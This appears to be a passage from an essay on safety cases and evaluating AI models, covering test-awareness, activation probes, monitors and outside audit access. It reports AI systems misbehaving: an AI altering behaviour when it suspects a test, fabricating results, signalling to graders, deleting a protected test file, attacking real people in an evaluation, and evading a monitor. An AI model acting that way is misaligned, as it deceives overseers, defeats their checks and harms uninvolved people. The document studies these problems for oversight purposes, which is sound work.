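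The requirement for sequences is stricter than the one for single images. If a network missed 7% of pedestrians at random, it would miss the same pedestrian at least twice in about 4% of five-image runs. The limit for such runs is 1%, so the network could miss no more than about 3.3% of single images. Real misses tend to come in groups, because consecutive images look alike. In the extreme case, where the network misses a pedestrian in all five images or in none, it could miss no more than 1% of single images.

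No step in this argument depends on what the detector's neurons represent. The safety case uses the internals only in that the developers chose and trained the network and recorded how they did so. Analysing its features might help explain a failed test or suggest a kind of pedestrian missing from the test data. The argument would still need the tests, and its conclusion applies only to the simple simulated conditions that Borg and colleagues defined.

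## Examinations of released language models

The developers of the SMIRK braking system could start from a hazard and work out how many pedestrians the network was allowed to miss. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose language model, because people use the same model to write letters, repair software and carry out long tasks unattended. No one has a complete list of the ways it could do harm, let alone a permitted failure rate for each. Its flaws come from ordinary training, not from experimenters who planted them and know what an examination should find. The network also performs most of the product's functions.

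Developers publish much of their evidence in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Most of this evidence comes from output tests. Some developers have added white-box analysis, partly because models have become good at recognising tests.

### When a model suspects a test

An alignment evaluation puts a model in an invented situation where it could do something its developer would not want. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They also studied how well models can tell such scenarios from real use, and how inclined they are to do so.

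Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model behaves well in all of them. By the 3/p rule, it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. But if it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 96% of the scenarios, only 40 of them could have revealed the problem, and the limit rises to about 7%. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, all 1,000 scenarios count and the limit stays at 0.3%. An assessor therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes behaviour as well as how often it occurs.

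Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model able to deceive and to tell when it is being tested may seem harmless in evaluations but act differently in use, like the unsafe model in Srivastava's proof.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people, who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models.

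They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, because the suspicion may have caused it.

### Reading suspicion from the activations

A model may represent its situation as a test without saying so in its output, so developers look for signs of this in its activations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, describes two methods. One is a probe based on the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that present a situation as a test and on prompts that don't. The other is an activation verbaliser, which turns the activations at one point in a text into a short written description.

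In one scenario, the model had instructions to work advertisements into its answers to cooking questions without telling the user. It wrote nothing about a test, but the verbaliser's descriptions included "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity".

For later models, Anthropic has used an automated investigator with similar tools. It reports the share of transcripts in which suspicion of being evaluated appears to affect the model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives these figures for several models, and the table includes two of them.

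| Model | What the evaluators counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Turns in ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic with unwritten suspicion | 0.3% |
| Mythos Preview | Turns in test conversations with written or unwritten suspicion | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | Whole test conversations with unwritten suspicion | About 29% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Test transcripts in which suspicion appears to shape a choice | 35% |
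| Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, before release | UK AISI cases in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

Only the 35% and 43% figures are directly comparable. A conversation has many turns, so even a low rate per turn can affect a large share of conversations.

The methods also disagree. Anthropic found the probe noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbaliser's results, and had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. There is no independent record of what the model suspected, so nobody can tell which method is right when they differ. The verbaliser may partly be reacting to the subject of the conversation. In one scenario, a user asked the shopping assistant of an illegal marketplace to buy weapons-grade uranium, which would look like a test to almost any reader. The low rate in coding sessions shows that the verbaliser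 doesn't report suspicion everywhere, but those sessions were also about much more ordinary subjects.

### What happened when researchers suppressed it

Anthropic's researchers steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from suspecting a test, to find out whether that suspicion affects its behaviour. They calculated directions for three concepts: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when unobserved. They suppressed each direction while the model went through automated behavioural tests. As a control, they also suppressed directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. They steered about as strongly as they could without garbling the model's answers.

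With suspicion suppressed, the model wrote less often about being tested and misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with suspicion suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two of Anthropic's earlier models without steering. Anthropic describes the results as in line with those for previous models.

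This experiment is more informative than any count of suspicious transcripts because it changed the model's suspicion of being tested and measured the effect. It suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat better than it was, but not that they hid a completely different pattern of behaviour. However, steering may not have removed all of the suspicion, and the released version could behave differently. Tests also resemble malicious requests, so suppressing the model's recognition of tests might also have suppressed its recognition of suspicious requests. The model would then help with harmful requests more often even if recognising tests had never restrained it, and the comparison with unrelated directions would not reveal this.

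In the white-box analysis described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the automated investigator examined transcripts that monitors had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. The account includes no suppression experiment. In one transcript, the model could not run code but reported that one of its two game-playing strategies "wins decisively" in its runs. The verbaliser described this passage as fabricated. In other cases, the model appeared to recognise that its environment was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

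According to cheema, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Without that estimate, an assessor can't tell how far to discount the model's good test results.

### OpenAI's use of written reasoning

OpenAI has relied more on the reasoning its models write while working through a problem. For its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, it used a monitor to check this reasoning for deception. The monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 4.8% for the older model o3.

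The following month, OpenAI and Apollo Research published experiments on test recognition in o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The models acted covertly less often when they treated the situation as an evaluation in their reasoning than when they did not. Anthropic altered activations and OpenAI worked with written reasoning, but both found that models behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's result came months too late to influence the release of either model.

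Written reasoning is easier to check than activations, but a monitor that reads it misses anything the model leaves out. During training, Mythos Preview once used macros (small automated scripts) despite instructions not to, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Its text never mentioned a grader, but the verbaliser described the variable as a signal to potential checkers.

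In another case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. The verbaliser again described thoughts about grading, while a sparse autoencoder found features for rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic trusted the verbaliser and suspected that the autoencoder was too small. That may be right, but an outside assessor would need a way to check. Anthropic did not test whether the model's apparent thoughts about graders affected its behaviour.

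### How the findings entered release decisions

Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and gave access only to a limited group of partners, for defensive security work. It did so mainly because tests of the model's outputs had shown that it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

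For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of that risk from very low to low. It attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to anything it had found in the activations. In both cases, the decision or rating changed because of observed behaviour, and white-box analysis was supporting evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the alignment assessment part of a wider argument, much like a safety case. The assessment is one of the report's four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Other claims concern what monitoring and restrictions would prevent if the assessment were wrong. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

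None of this provides a rule for turning an internal finding into a decision. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, although he thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 is low.

### The argument over outside access

Outsiders can't repeat most of these analyses because they don't have the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With access to its internals, auditors can search for harmful inputs more effectively, study activations and retrain the model, and they can choose better tests if they also have documents about its training and use. The experiments with planted flaws support the case for retraining better than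 the case for studying activations.

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared the access its evidence assumes with the access outside evaluators normally get. They scored 16 as amber, meaning outsiders could check the claims only partly, under special arrangements. They scored three as red because the necessary access is not available in practice. Singapore's framework was part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution had no score.

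Seth and Sankarapu scored the instruments by their own judgement and checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts. They define an instrument as green if evaluators already have the access it assumes. Yet eight of the instruments they scored amber assume only access to outputs, which evaluators have. They seem instead to have scored how hard the underlying safety claims are to verify. Their central argument, that output tests cannot rule out a hidden aim, doesn't depend on the scores.

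Current law requires little inspection of models' internals. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, but doesn't specify white-box analysis. The Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Unlike private evaluators, the Commission has the right to request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

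The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further on outside testing. Signatories agree to use qualified external evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of a released model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both. Evaluators can do a lot with this access even if they can't see the model's activations.

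California's SB-53 requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It does not require an independent audit before release. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu describe it as having no civil penalties.

Access depends on what the developer agrees to. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, examined Mythos 5.2 before release by sending it prompts and using some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at METR, had access only to Anthropic's report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or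 redacted their review, but made no redactions. They expected later reviews to have different terms.

### Objections and supervised access

Developers have good reasons to protect the weights. A stolen copy would give a competitor the product and let a criminal remove its safeguards. White-box findings can also be dangerous, because an analyst who locates the part of a model responsible for refusing harmful requests also shows attackers what to disable.

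Casper and colleagues recommend a combination of technical, physical and legal safeguards so that auditors can work with a model without taking a copy. Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs agreed calculations without revealing the model's weights. A developer would make a specific claim, such as that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would support the claim with a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside verifier would then try to reproduce all three results inside the enclave and publish the outcome either way.

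The two sides would agree on a computing limit in advance, for example one day on a single high-end graphics processor. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small patching experiments are already feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Current enclaves would be too slow for models with more than 405 billion. The comparison also requires the model as it was before safety training, which developers may be especially reluctant to share.

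False confidence is harder to deal with, because a partial explanation may persuade a regulator even if it leaves out the mechanism that matters. Seth and Sankarapu call this the strongest objection to their proposal, and Barez and colleagues list it among the risks of white-box analysis. The proposed reply is to require the three kinds of evidence to agree. That would catch some mistakes, but a developer could train a model to look safe on all three without making it safer.

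The trial also sets a weak standard for probes: an AUC of at least 0.95. The *AgentDecept* probe met it but missed most deceptive cases when false alarms had to be rare. The developer's claim must also be one that the verifier can settle using a set of test examples. A claim about refusals would qualify, but outsiders can already test refusals through outputs. The claim "this model has no hidden aim" would not qualify. The trial could therefore show whether outsiders can reproduce white-box findings, but not whether those findings can support claims that outputs can't support.

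Supervised access is easier to justify for retraining experiments, which don't depend on explaining activations, and for internal documents, which can show what the developer tested and how.

### What surrounds the weights

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 have the same weights. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. Examining the weights would give the same result for both, although the two products carry different risks.

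The same is true of the tools a customer connects. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an agent can do more harm when it has more access or works where more is at stake. For example, a model that sometimes deletes the wrong file can do more harm in a hospital's records system than on a test computer.

Safeguards can also have side effects that no examination of the main model would reveal. Anthropic repeated its behaviour tests on Fable 5.1 with the filters switched on. When a filter blocks a request, an older, less capable model takes over the conversation. Scores became slightly worse in several categories because the older models were also less well aligned. Anthropic notes that these models were less able to help with anything harmful, so a worse score doesn't necessarily mean more danger.

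Monitors need testing together with the model they watch. In one set of tests, Mythos 5.1 was told to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without making a monitor, another Claude model, suspicious. It succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor couldn't read its reasoning and in 16% to 17% when the monitor could. Access to the reasoning helped the monitor, but Mythos 5.1 wrote very little reasoning and did almost as well with extended reasoning switched off. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

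Testing one part of a monitoring system doesn't show that the whole system works. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview to make clear that its simulated attacks had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. An attack that this component would catch might still succeed if the component never received the relevant record or if nobody acted on its alarm.

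Rare behavior can still occur often in a widely used model. Anthropic's internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it examined. If the model gave 10 million responses a day, that rate could mean up to 1,000 cases daily. Whether they cause harm depends on what the model can access and how quickly someone stops it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Gradual release has an advantage over invented scenarios because a model is less likely to suspect a test in real use. In Anthropic's ordinary coding sessions, Mythos Preview showed signs of suspecting a test in only 0.3% of turns, so suspicion is unlikely to explain a clean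 record there. But a record of real use covers only the tasks people have given the model so far, and it can show a serious failure only after that failure has affected someone.
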